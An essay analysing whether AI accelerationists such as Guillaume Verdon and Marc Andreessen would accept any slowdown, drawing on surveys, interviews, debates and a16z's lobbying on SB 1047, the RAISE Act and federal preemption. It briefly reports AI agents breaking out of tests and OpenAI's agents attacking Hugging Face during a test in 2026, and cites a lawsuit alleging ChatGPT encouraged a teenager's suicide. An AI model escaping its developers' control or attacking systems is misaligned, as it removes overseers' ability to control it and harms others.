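Researchers have begun to look for non-negotiable views about AI, mainly among people who dislike it. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. An expanded version of the study analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that they moralised AI about as much as they did genetically modified food and vaccines. In a grading task, participants whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them.

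The researchers see this indifference to benefits as evidence that people form moral intuitions first and find reasons later. That may be true of many people, but someone who objects to AI art because they think it copies artists' work without permission would have no reason to change their mind on learning that it was useful. One of the researchers, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), accepts in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is. Her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, stresses in his introduction to the essay that people who moralise AI are a minority.

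To tell the two apart, a survey has to change the consequences and see whether the answers change. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes how the economic sociologist James Riley and Simon Friis did this with 2,357 American adults. Participants judged whether AI should take over various occupations, first with its current abilities and then assuming it did the work better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations they would let AI take over rose from 30% to 58%. A small group of jobs, including clergy and childcare workers, stayed off limits however well AI performed.

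Other surveys also suggest that most people weigh costs and benefits. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities very accurately predicted how acceptable people found each use: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 American adults, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they hoped for medical breakthroughs and wanted to keep ahead of China.

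These surveys measure opposition to AI, so they don't show how many accelerationists have an absolute commitment to speed. A researcher could find out by asking accelerationists whether they would still oppose a pause if it prevented more deaths than it caused.

### What moral accusations do

Verdon said that algorithms amplify the intensity of the Beff Jezos account, and some research has tested whether moral language spreads further. In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues analysed about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. The association was stronger among people with similar politics than between opposing sides.

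In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested the idea on several sets of tweets and found that it predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd theory that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Jay Van Bavel ran a larger replication, and their combined analysis of several million tweets still found an effect, but a smaller one, of about 13% more retweets per word. All these studies are correlational, so it remains uncertain whether the word "murder" helped the manifesto spread.

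The evidence that moral arguments make compromise harder is better because it comes from experiments. In those described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, participants read about hiring algorithms or crime-surveillance technology. Some read moral objections, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy, while others read a neutral description or, for surveillance, an objection to its cost. Both the moral and the cost arguments persuaded people, but only the moral ones made them less willing to compromise. An account that uses "murder" as a provocation may therefore attract followers who take the word more seriously than its author does.

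These experiments measured how the arguments affected the readers they were meant to persuade, not the people accused in them. Someone who asks for a pause to protect his children would probably not be more willing to compromise after being called a murderer, but that is a guess.

Some opponents of AI make similar accusations against its builders. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for the wrongful death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and that the company had rushed its safety testing. The next month the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, saying that companies racing to build more powerful AI were putting everyone's lives at risk. A court can examine the evidence about the Raines' son's death, but Reichstadter's charge, like Andreessen's, depends on a forecast.

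### Which arguments for speed allow a trade?

An accelerationist who opposes a slowdown because it leads to deaths should support one that prevents more deaths than it causes. He may think that blocking a cure is worse than failing to prevent an AI disaster, and give deaths from delay extra weight. If w is that weight, the break-even condition becomes

N × Δp > w × L

where N is the number of people alive, Δp the cut in extinction risk and L the lives lost to the slowdown. If w is 1,000, the one-year delay in the worked example has to cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.002. That is a demanding standard, but evidence could meet it. For someone with a protected value against slowing AI, w is infinite and no cut in the risk is enough.

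The manifesto's opposition to delay sounds non-negotiable, but its reasoning allows trade-offs. "Any deceleration" suggests that a week's delay is as wrong as ten years', which is how people with protected values often talk. But the manifesto condemns delay because it causes deaths, and ten years would cause far more deaths than a week. Even an adherent who considers human life sacred could accept a pause that saved more people than it harmed, because he would be trading lives for lives.

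An appeal to the will of the universe doesn't involve this trade-off. If people ought to help intelligence and energy use grow, the number of lives a pause saves matters only as far as those lives contribute to growth. But the argument can still allow a slowdown, because growth would stop if careless development destroyed civilisation. An adherent could rule out a slowdown only by assuming that machines would continue the growth without people.

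Some accelerationists object mainly to government force. A rule that the state must never stop willing developers comes closer to a protected value than either of the other arguments, because it forbids an action whatever the results. But most people who dislike regulation still accept laws against selling poison, so a useful question for them is what makes AI different.

### Four tests

The research suggests four questions to ask about anyone who calls slowing AI a crime.

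| Question | Expected of a non-negotiable value | Expected of a negotiable view |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person name a condition for accepting a slowdown? | No benefit would be enough | Some evidence or event would be enough |
| Does the person accept partial rules? | Refuses small limits as firmly as large ones | Accepts some and bargains over others |
| Does the person hold the line at a cost to themselves? | Gives up money, allies or influence for it | Gives way if the cost is high enough |
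| Does the person change view when the facts change? | Keeps the conclusion and finds new reasons | Moves with the evidence |

An accelerationist's condition for accepting a pause is evidence that the value is negotiable only if the condition could be met before it is too late to pause. Someone who would accept a pause after proof that AI will kill everyone has conceded almost nothing, since nobody is likely to have that proof beforehand. A more meaningful condition would be models repeatedly escaping their developers' control, which people can observe. Accelerationists who state no exceptions may still have some, because Baron and Leshner's participants often found exceptions only when someone asked for them.

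Accepting a partial rule can be a tactic. A company might support a weak federal law because it would override stricter state laws, so one has to check whether the rule would slow AI development and what the company gets in return.

The best test of sincerity is what someone will sacrifice for a value. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes sacred values as stable and likely to inspire sacrifices. Reichstadter's hunger strike is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. An investor in AI usually gains by opposing a slowdown, so his opposition shows little about his principles. Opposing a rule that protected his own companies from smaller rivals would show more. But giving way under pressure doesn't prove that someone was insincere, because people often break rules they sincerely hold and regret it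 later.

A change of view is hard to judge because the facts are rarely clear. Someone who thought the danger from AI was one in a million could take the break-ins of 2026 seriously and still reasonably oppose a pause. His continued opposition would be more revealing if he had predicted that AI agents would never break out of a test and then, after they did, defended the same policy with a different argument.

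## What do leading accelerationists say when pressed?

Guillaume Verdon has answered far more questions about limits on AI than any other leading accelerationist. He has talked with a curious interviewer (December 2023), a determined opponent (February 2024) and an admirer (2026). Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and bayeslord have said much less about what limits they would accept.

### Verdon on audits and liability

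A few weeks after Forbes identified Verdon, the podcaster Lex Fridman read him four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, 2023). The proposals would give independent auditors access to AI laboratories, direct a third of AI research budgets to safety, require companies to take safety measures if they found dangerous capabilities in a model, and make companies liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

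Verdon had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected this to make customers choose reliable products. He had no objection to audits, but thought auditing firms would appear without any law because buyers would want proof that a product worked. He called the spending target arbitrary. He didn't respond to the proposal about dangerous capabilities, which is the closest to a condition for stopping.

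So Verdon accepts some law, since courts have to enforce liability. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage goes bankrupt after covering 1% of it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Legislators could make developers buy insurance, which would suit Verdon's preference for markets, but he didn't suggest it.

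When Fridman asked if there was any case for caution between a full stop and full speed, Verdon said that "the market will exhibit caution", because people don't invest in things that harm them. Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation and bad information. Verdon replied that this was why people needed free speech.

He also refused to estimate the probability that AI will kill most or all people. He said that society is too chaotic for such forecasts and that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures. But he also said that tyranny by a few people who control AI was much more likely than the scenarios he associated with *The Terminator*. He can't rank two probabilities if he can't estimate either even roughly. History supports his concern about tyranny, because concentrated power has often led to atrocities. But nobody has built a superintelligence before, so the lack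 of past AI catastrophes is little evidence of how likely one is.

Verdon asks people who fear extinction to describe each step that leads to it and give each a probability. That is a reasonable request, and he could do the same for the steps from a one-year pause to permanent tyranny.

He told Fridman that he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. He worried that safety is "the perfect cover" for centralising power, because officials can always ask for a little more of it. He said that AI safety advocates had proposed a "global panopticon" that would watch everything people do, probably meaning the Bostrom paper that had also alarmed bayeslord. He also objected to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, saying it would make people register their graphics processors (the chips that run AI) with the government. He feared that this would discourage open-source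 developers. The order actually asked for reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ calculations or owned very large computing clusters, and no hobbyist came near either threshold.

### Connor Leahy's questions

Connor Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and favours strict limits on the development of powerful AI. He debated Verdon for almost three hours on a podcast, MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Leahy opened by asking whether any technology should be banned, and they discussed this for about 15 minutes before moving on to leaded petrol.

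In his debate with Connor Leahy, Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, eventually agreed that some technologies might need to be banned. *My Thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy Debate*, written by a viewer who considered himself closer to e/acc than to its critics in practice, describes the opening as insufferable because Verdon kept avoiding a direct question.

This concession is small, but it means an accelerationist can't reject a limit on AI just because it is a limit. If a ban can sometimes be right, he has to explain why AI isn't one of the exceptions.

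Leaded petrol is a good test of Verdon's faith in markets. Refiners and drivers gained from it, while the lead damaged the brains of children who had no say in the purchase. A parent who switched to unleaded fuel did almost nothing to protect his own children, because everyone else's exhaust was still in the air. Governments had to ban the sale of leaded petrol, and Algeria became the last country to do so, in 2021. AI can raise the same problem, because a program that is good at breaking into computers may satisfy the customer who buys it while harming other people.

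A much longer set of notes, *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, describes Verdon as several characters. The first was reasonable, agreed with many of the critic's views and was willing to discuss how much risk was worth taking. At one point he said that growth and capturing free energy weren't his only ultimate values, which leaves room for a slowdown that protects something else. The second made much bolder claims, and Verdon moved between the two during the same conversation. The third appears only on Twitter.

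During the debate, Leahy explained that societies put limits on competition and that the state ultimately backs those limits with force. Verdon told him the remark was a mistake but did not seem seriously worried by it, and both men said afterwards that it had been a good discussion. Verdon then accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. The critic strongly dislikes the Twitter persona, so his account isn't neutral. But if he has the order of events right, Verdon treated the remark as a slip during the debate and only later, in front of his followers, as a call for violence.

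### Verdon in 2026

Verdon gave his most recent long interview to the physicist Steve Hsu, whose podcast released it in July 2026. They recorded it for a documentary while at Manifest, a Berkeley conference where many people who want a pause in AI development were also staying. Hsu wasn't an opponent. He complained that his fellow film-makers had made the documentary too gloomy, and he joked about having to barricade the door against an "army of doomers".

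Verdon said he used to want no centralisation at all, but now thinks some balance is necessary. Because little information reaches the top of a society, he thinks the top should send few instructions down. His model is the Federal Reserve, which sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said, but he thought none of the current proposals had the right scope, and that it was best to have no regulation until people worked out how the technology functions.

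This is a condition of sorts, but he didn't say how anyone would know it had been met. Models also keep changing, so lawmakers could wait indefinitely. Many people who want a pause cite the same ignorance to argue the opposite, that companies shouldn't build more powerful systems until somebody understands the present ones.

His comparison with the Federal Reserve also applies, awkwardly for him, to a cap on the computing power that a company may use to train one model. The cap would be a single number too, and companies could do as they liked below it. It could even reduce what he called the greatest danger, a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, because it would hold back only the leaders. Verdon would probably still reject it. He wants a "Second Amendment for AI compute", after the American right to bear arms, so that governments can't keep AI hardware for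 themselves. But he added that not everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement, so a cap that affected only the largest training runs might be compatible with that right.

One of the film-makers asked Verdon whether he would want China to stop frontier development too if the United States did, or to carry on. Verdon didn't choose, and said that both countries would secretly continue despite any agreement because there was too much to gain. He also disliked comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which he said only destroy, while intelligence creates order. But countries have had to control nuclear technology because it can produce both electricity and bombs. International inspectors monitor uranium in civilian power stations so that governments can't secretly use it for weapons.

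Reliable inspections would answer Verdon's objection about secret cheating, but he has a deeper one. Hsu argued that controlling AI would require a world government, since any country left out would win, and that whoever ran it could control everyone else. Verdon agreed, and said such a government would have to police "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. He described it as *1984* with AI and said he would rather die than let it happen, then added that he might move to Mars with Elon Musk instead.

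He came closest to refusing any trade-off when he rejected tyranny. Whether a pause leads to tyranny depends on how much policing it needs. In 2023 Verdon told Fridman that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. Governments could therefore enforce a short pause on the biggest training runs by watching a few companies and very large data centres, without searching people's homes. Enforcement would become harder if Verdon's own company, Extropic, succeeded. He hopes its hardware will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, which could eventually let much smaller groups train powerful models.

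### Does Verdon think a slowdown is murder?

Verdon did not repeat the murder claim to Fridman or Hsu. He told Hsu that the loss from "killing AI in the womb" was too large to estimate, but that phrase treats the technology as the victim. With Fridman he spoke of a responsibility to the many future people that a larger civilisation could support. In 2026 he did mention patients, saying that AI could extend healthy life and save lives, but he described this as a benefit and did not accuse anyone of killing them.

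When Fridman asked whether mortality was a feature or a bug, Verdon said, "I am for death." He explained that people, companies and empires have to die so that new ones can replace them, and that a king who lived for ever would be a problem. He wants longer lives, partly because the world takes longer to understand than it used to, but he doesn't want immortality, and he repeated this to Hsu. He can still think it is terrible for a child to die of leukaemia while a cure waits, but someone who believes that death keeps a society healthy isn't likely to base his case against a slowdown on the number of people who die.

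The slogan "Accelerate or die" also becomes milder when Verdon explains it. Hsu suggested that it meant people who don't accelerate will lose to people who do. Verdon agreed, saying that those who don't "just get faded out". His explanation makes the slogan a bleak prediction about which genes and ideas will survive rather than a threat.

### What he thinks of his opponents

Verdon was asked what he says to someone at a party who fears that AI will kill everyone. He said he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder, then took it back, saying it was a joke. He doesn't think most people with this fear are bad, but he suspects that some of their bosses use their good intentions to gain power. He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei a good person who doesn't realise how many dishonest people might take over his company.

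His main complaint is that fear of AI makes disaster more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's old research group at Warwick for an idea that helps bring about what it describes. In his example, someone obsessed with dangerous viruses studies them, and then one leaks from the laboratory. He also thinks threatening to bomb data centres could give future AI systems a reason to treat humans as enemies.

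The virus example has some merit, because research into dangers sometimes creates them. But engineers who imagine how a bridge might collapse usually prevent collapses, so a good argument must distinguish research that creates dangers from research that prevents them. As Verdon uses it, the idea is almost impossible to argue against, because anyone who points out a danger counts as part of its cause.

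### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen has mostly faced friendly questioners. Five days after publishing the manifesto, he discussed it with his business partner in the episode *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). Listeners sent in the questions through Twitter. Their firm's summary covers quality of life, marginalised communities and humanity's long-term future, but doesn't mention the murder claim. When James Pethokoukis asked Andreessen directly about that claim, he stood by it.

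Marc Andreessen accepts laws against harmful uses of AI but opposes limits on how fast anyone develops it. His clearest statement on rules is his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that most harmful uses of AI are already crimes, so the police should enforce existing laws, and that governments should use AI to strengthen their defences. He would let large companies build as fast as they can, as long as no rules protect them from start-ups and open-source developers.

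In the same essay, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because a machine has no more wishes than a toaster. He asked those who disagree what hypothesis they are testing, what would disprove it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade him to stop. A program that pursues a badly chosen goal can also do harm without wanting anything.

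Andreessen was harder on his opponents in that essay than in the manifesto. He wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult, though he accepted that some members were sincere.

In later long interviews he talked more about control. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had said that spring they expected two or three large companies to dominate AI under close government supervision, and had advised him not to fund AI start-ups. That would have been very bad for his firm, and it is also a reasonable worry. But it is a complaint about who controls AI, and a government could address it without making AI arrive any sooner.

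### Bayeslord and Garry Tan

Bayeslord, who is still anonymous, seems to have made no clear statement about what would justify a pause. In his known remarks from 2023, he favors the technical work of making AI reliable but is hostile to anyone who wants power over it. The complaint in the Notes about "over-regulating" leaves room for some rules, but he doesn't seem to have named any he would accept.

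According to Xenogothic, Tan's tweet calling e/acc nonpartisan was a reply to a video essay by the YouTuber Joe Scott. Scott had described accelerationism as a politics of making things worse until society collapses, which Tan called "disconnected from reality". Tan was explaining what the movement wants, so he had no reason to discuss a pause or the murder claim.

At the Economic Club of Washington in September 2024, Tan said that AI would probably need some regulation. He praised the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and warned against letting a few companies monopolise the technology. This is a limited concession, because a voluntary framework doesn't force anyone to slow down. Still, he seems to think regulation can be done well or badly, and nothing in those remarks suggests that he thinks supporters of a slowdown are killing people.

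### How much of it is a joke?

On Twitter, Beff Jezos has called e/acc "a memetic optimism virus", "a meta-religion" and "not a cult". When Fridman asked whether it was a cult, Verdon replied, "Define cult?" He said members sometimes did cult-like things for fun, such as calling thermodynamics their god, and that he enjoyed leaving people unsure whether the movement was serious, which he called meta-irony. His serious answer was that cults stop people from leaving or starting rivals, while e/acc has no organisation and encourages people to make their own versions.

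Verdon has also explained why he exaggerates. He told Hsu that Twitter rewards both furious agreement and furious disagreement, so opinions there tend to settle at two extremes. When he arrived, he saw a strong extreme in favour of AI safety and nothing to balance it. He set out to create the opposite extreme with an "instrumental character", regardless of his own opinions, because he thinks policy follows the most common opinions. He could post a hundred short tweets a day, and hardly anyone read the long, careful ones. He told Fridman that the best balance between centralisation and decentralisation was always somewhere in the middle.

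This is good evidence against reading Beff's tweets literally. Verdon was bargaining in public, and he opened by asking for more than he expected to get. But in the calmer setting of 2026 he wanted no AI regulation for now, which is not a middle position. The Beff character is ruder than Verdon, but they seem to agree on regulation.

The humour can also hide a real commitment. Verdon told Fridman that the early movement used jokes as camouflage, to "sneak in deep truths", because serious people find it hard to argue with a cartoon frog. Someone who makes a claim this way can keep it if people like it and say he was joking if it offends them. Verdon also said that he first thought of Beff as a separate character, but that the two had merged in his mind even before Forbes identified him. An earlier joke of his also became serious. He started a business selling NFTs (tokens that record ownership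 of a digital item) as an April Fools' joke, and kept it going when it made real money.

His actions suggest that he believes at least part of what he says. He gave up a secure career at Google, moved in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on processors for his new company. Taking such a considerable risk shows a commitment to building AI hardware, but he could have done the same while supporting a pause on training frontier models.

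Andreessen, who wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder, seems to have meant it. He called himself an "un-ironic" accelerationist months before the manifesto came out, and when he had the chance to say that the line was a provocation, he defended it.

### Who has changed their mind?

Before AI companies began calling for a slower pace in 2026, no prominent adherent appears to have left e/acc and publicly explained why. Some may have left quietly, since anyone who loses interest can delete the label from their profile.

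Vitalik Buterin was never one of e/acc's leaders, though he is sometimes treated as a defector because his defensive accelerationism (d/acc) looks like a branch of it. In "My techno-optimism", from November 2023, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm, but he made an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans. Verdon told Fridman that d/acc was trying to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

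Elon Musk moved toward accelerationism. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, but that month he also registered his own AI company, xAI, which he launched publicly in July. At the end of that year, Verdon found Musk's support for AI regulation somewhat contradictory and advised people to look at "the actions, not just the words". By 2026 Verdon was telling Hsu that Musk's plans for his companies were pure e/acc. It isn't clear that Musk changed his mind about the danger, since he may always have thought AI dangerous and preferred to be among those building it.

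Verdon also said he often gets messages from former doomers who had been depressed and who, after reading about e/acc, started companies instead of joining AI safety labs. He named none of them, and people he failed to persuade, or who later changed their minds again, have little reason to write to him.

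## What have accelerationist investors done when AI laws were written?

Andreessen's firm, a16z, has written to legislators, published its own proposals for AI laws and helped pay for election campaigns. This record shows what accelerationist investors will accept better than interviews do, because legislators can take up an offer and hold the firm to it. It doesn't show what founders such as Verdon and bayeslord would accept.

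### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. The state could have fined them 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

a16z campaigned against the bill, and Wiener accused the firm of misleading people about it. a16z (2024) answered him on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Several of his objections were good ones. By his reading, the $100 million threshold didn't protect people who modified an existing model, so a start-up that adapted a large open model could have taken on heavy duties. Executives would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might do. Nobody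 can measure that well, and Ramaswamy expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable risk. He also warned that hackers could exploit a built-in "kill switch".

Other objections were weaker. Ramaswamy called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, while a start-up's funding has to cover all its expenses. He also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden trade between states far more than it helped Californians. One case he cited, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), only partly supports him. Most of the justices accepted that courts can weigh such burdens, but the Supreme Court still let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state.

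In the letter, written ten months after the manifesto, Ramaswamy called Wiener's wish to protect Californians "a laudable goal" and argued about jobs, China and legal drafting. He did not claim that the bill would kill anyone. He mentioned the firm's holdings in nearly 100 AI companies as a sign of its expertise. At the end he offered to work on rules for "minimizing the risk of negative outcomes", as long as they did not restrict innovation itself.

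Wiener changed the bill two weeks later. He removed the perjury provision and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model, which met two of a16z's best objections. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, called the changes "window dressing". So the main problem was the bill's basic approach. Ramaswamy had also complained that it regulated developers before they sold anything, which he considered a break with the way America had always treated software. No amendment could fix that without removing the substance of the bill.

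Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. He did not oppose safety rules in general, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes his statement that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. In December, Casado (2024) said in *a16z partner Martin Casado* that supporters of "common-sense AI regulation" were relieved by the veto, and he asked lawmakers to rely on evidence instead of "existential angst".

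### Who counts as "Little Tech"?

During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the "#1 threat" to technology start-ups, which they called Little Tech. They said the political efforts of their firm, a16z, were entirely about defending these companies. This is a frank statement of interest, since a16z makes its money by investing in them.

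The label also hides the common interest that start-ups and giants had in defeating SB 1047, even though they compete and paperwork burdens small companies more. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that a16z owned a stake in OpenAI, and that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to an organisation that was. That November, Andreessen and Horowitz issued *AI for Startups*, a joint statement with the heads of Microsoft, which recommended "responsible market-based approaches" to safety and praised open-source models.

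From 2025 a16z summed up its position as regulating the use of AI, not its development. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, told Marketplace in *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that governments should enforce consumer, civil rights and antitrust law against harmful uses. He said regulating development would be "a tax on math". a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* adds that any new law should address risks supported by evidence, and that its benefits should exceed its costs, including any harm to competition.

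The distinction suits fraud, where a person chooses to misuse a tool. It suits the events of 2026 less well, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. No customer had used the agents yet, so the damage came from development. A law against computer crime could punish someone who ordered such an attack, but apparently nobody ordered this one.

### The attempt to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill put no federal safety rules in their place. Andreessen supported the idea, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

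Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) attributes the defeat to resistance in both parties to giving the industry a blank cheque. In December, President Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states whose AI laws it considered too onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own, though, and the next president can withdraw the order.

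Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws, therefore still needed Congress and had to offer something in return. On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework that began with protecting children (Tree of Woe, 2026, *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*). In *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress*, the Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the framework but said it still lacked several essentials, and recommended national disclosure rules for frontier developers.

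The conditions attached to preempting state AI laws had grown again by June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that it would restrict state AI laws for three years. In exchange, frontier developers would have to disclose safety information, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo independent audits. Within a year, preemption proposals had gone from ten years with no safety rules to three years with compulsory audits. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

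### The firm's own proposal

a16z made its fullest offer in the week after Trump's December order. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm asks Congress to pass a law with nine parts and says that "smart regulation is essential". It warns that doing nothing would leave the market less competitive. Eight months before the order, according to Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), it had been attacking compulsory disclosure as a possible violation of the Constitution and a heavy burden on start-ups.

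| Subject | What a16z accepts | What it leaves out or rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | Criminal, consumer and civil rights law applies to people who use AI | Any loss of the usual legal defences |
| Children | Parental consent under 13; parental controls for teenagers; procedures for users who mention suicide | A blanket ban on minors using AI |
| Disclosure | Who built a model, its release date, intended uses, languages and terms | Trade secrets and the model's internal numbers; weaker models are exempt |
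| National security | A federal office tests for dangerous abilities, including weapons and evading human control | Any power to delay a release |
| States | They may punish harmful uses and hear injury claims | Rules on how developers build models |

Some of these concessions are substantive. The child protection rules would add costs for companies in which a16z has invested, including Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. The firm led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023, and parents later sued the company over the deaths of teenagers. But Character.AI had already announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s, so a law mandating parental controls would require less than the company planned to do.

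The disclosure rule is very light. It covers a model's name, release date, languages and terms of use, which developers normally publish anyway because customers need them. The firm compares its list of "AI model facts" to a nutrition label, but the list doesn't include any safety test results.

The roadmap's national security section comes closest to what advocates of a slowdown want. A federal office that tested whether models can escape human control might produce evidence that would justify a pause. Such testing seems inconsistent with Andreessen's 2023 essay, in which he treated the fear of AI choosing to kill people as a category error. The roadmap doesn't require companies to hand over their models, or say what the government should do if a model failed. The firm also asserts there that AI creates no additional cyber risk overall because it helps defenders as well as attackers. Even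 if that is true on average, a hospital with old software could still face more risk.

The firm accepts rules and even asks for some, but hardly any of them would slow the training or release of a model. The roadmap gives Congress the lead in regulating development, so a16z objects more firmly to state limits on it than to federal ones. Its main argument for this is constitutional. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* contends that state rules on development impose large costs outside the state, and suggests that legislators regulate harmful uses within their own state instead. a16z's *Preemption Explained* adds that start-ups lack the legal teams to follow conflicting state rules. A single federal rule requiring safety tests before release could answer both complaints, but the firm doesn't propose one.

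### New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its author

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the act makes certain frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more have to comply, as CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* notes, and Anthropic supported the bill. The objections from a16z went beyond the burden on small companies. Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, praised the act's treatment of start-ups but still objected that it regulated development and let a state take the lead.

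New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member, wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version would have forbidden large developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, called it a stupid bill that would hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead. Perault discussed it more calmly on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode titled *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, which also covered the difficulty of setting the right threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban on release and brought the text close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

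The industry's supporters had by then chosen Bores, who was running for Congress, as their first target. In August 2025, a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together. The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had opposed candidates unfriendly to the industry and supported friendly ones in 2024.

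The super PAC said it wanted a single national approach to AI regulation, which a spokesman, Jesse Hunt, called "a smart national regulatory framework" (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). In May 2026 it was supporting Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Days after the vote, he published the draft with compulsory audits. The donors were at least willing to back someone who was bargaining over audits, though this doesn't show that they wanted them.

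Most of the network's advertisements barely mentioned AI, if at all. Those against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies software to America's immigration enforcement agency. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. The attack over immigration had no bearing on the claim that Bores's law would kill patients, but voters in a Manhattan Democratic primary presumably cared more about immigration.

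Bores lost in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent $8 million against him, while Public First, a rival group that favours stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to help him. It is therefore hard to say how much the industry's money mattered. The RAISE Act was already law, so the campaign could only serve as a warning to other legislators.

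In November, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed for Congress won, with two races still undecided in the early count. The win rate overstates the network's influence because many of the candidates ran in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, relaying a report by WIRED, says most of those in competitive races lost. The losers included Darline Graham, a Republican senator from strongly Republican South Carolina. The network's Republican arm and a second pro-industry committee had together spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

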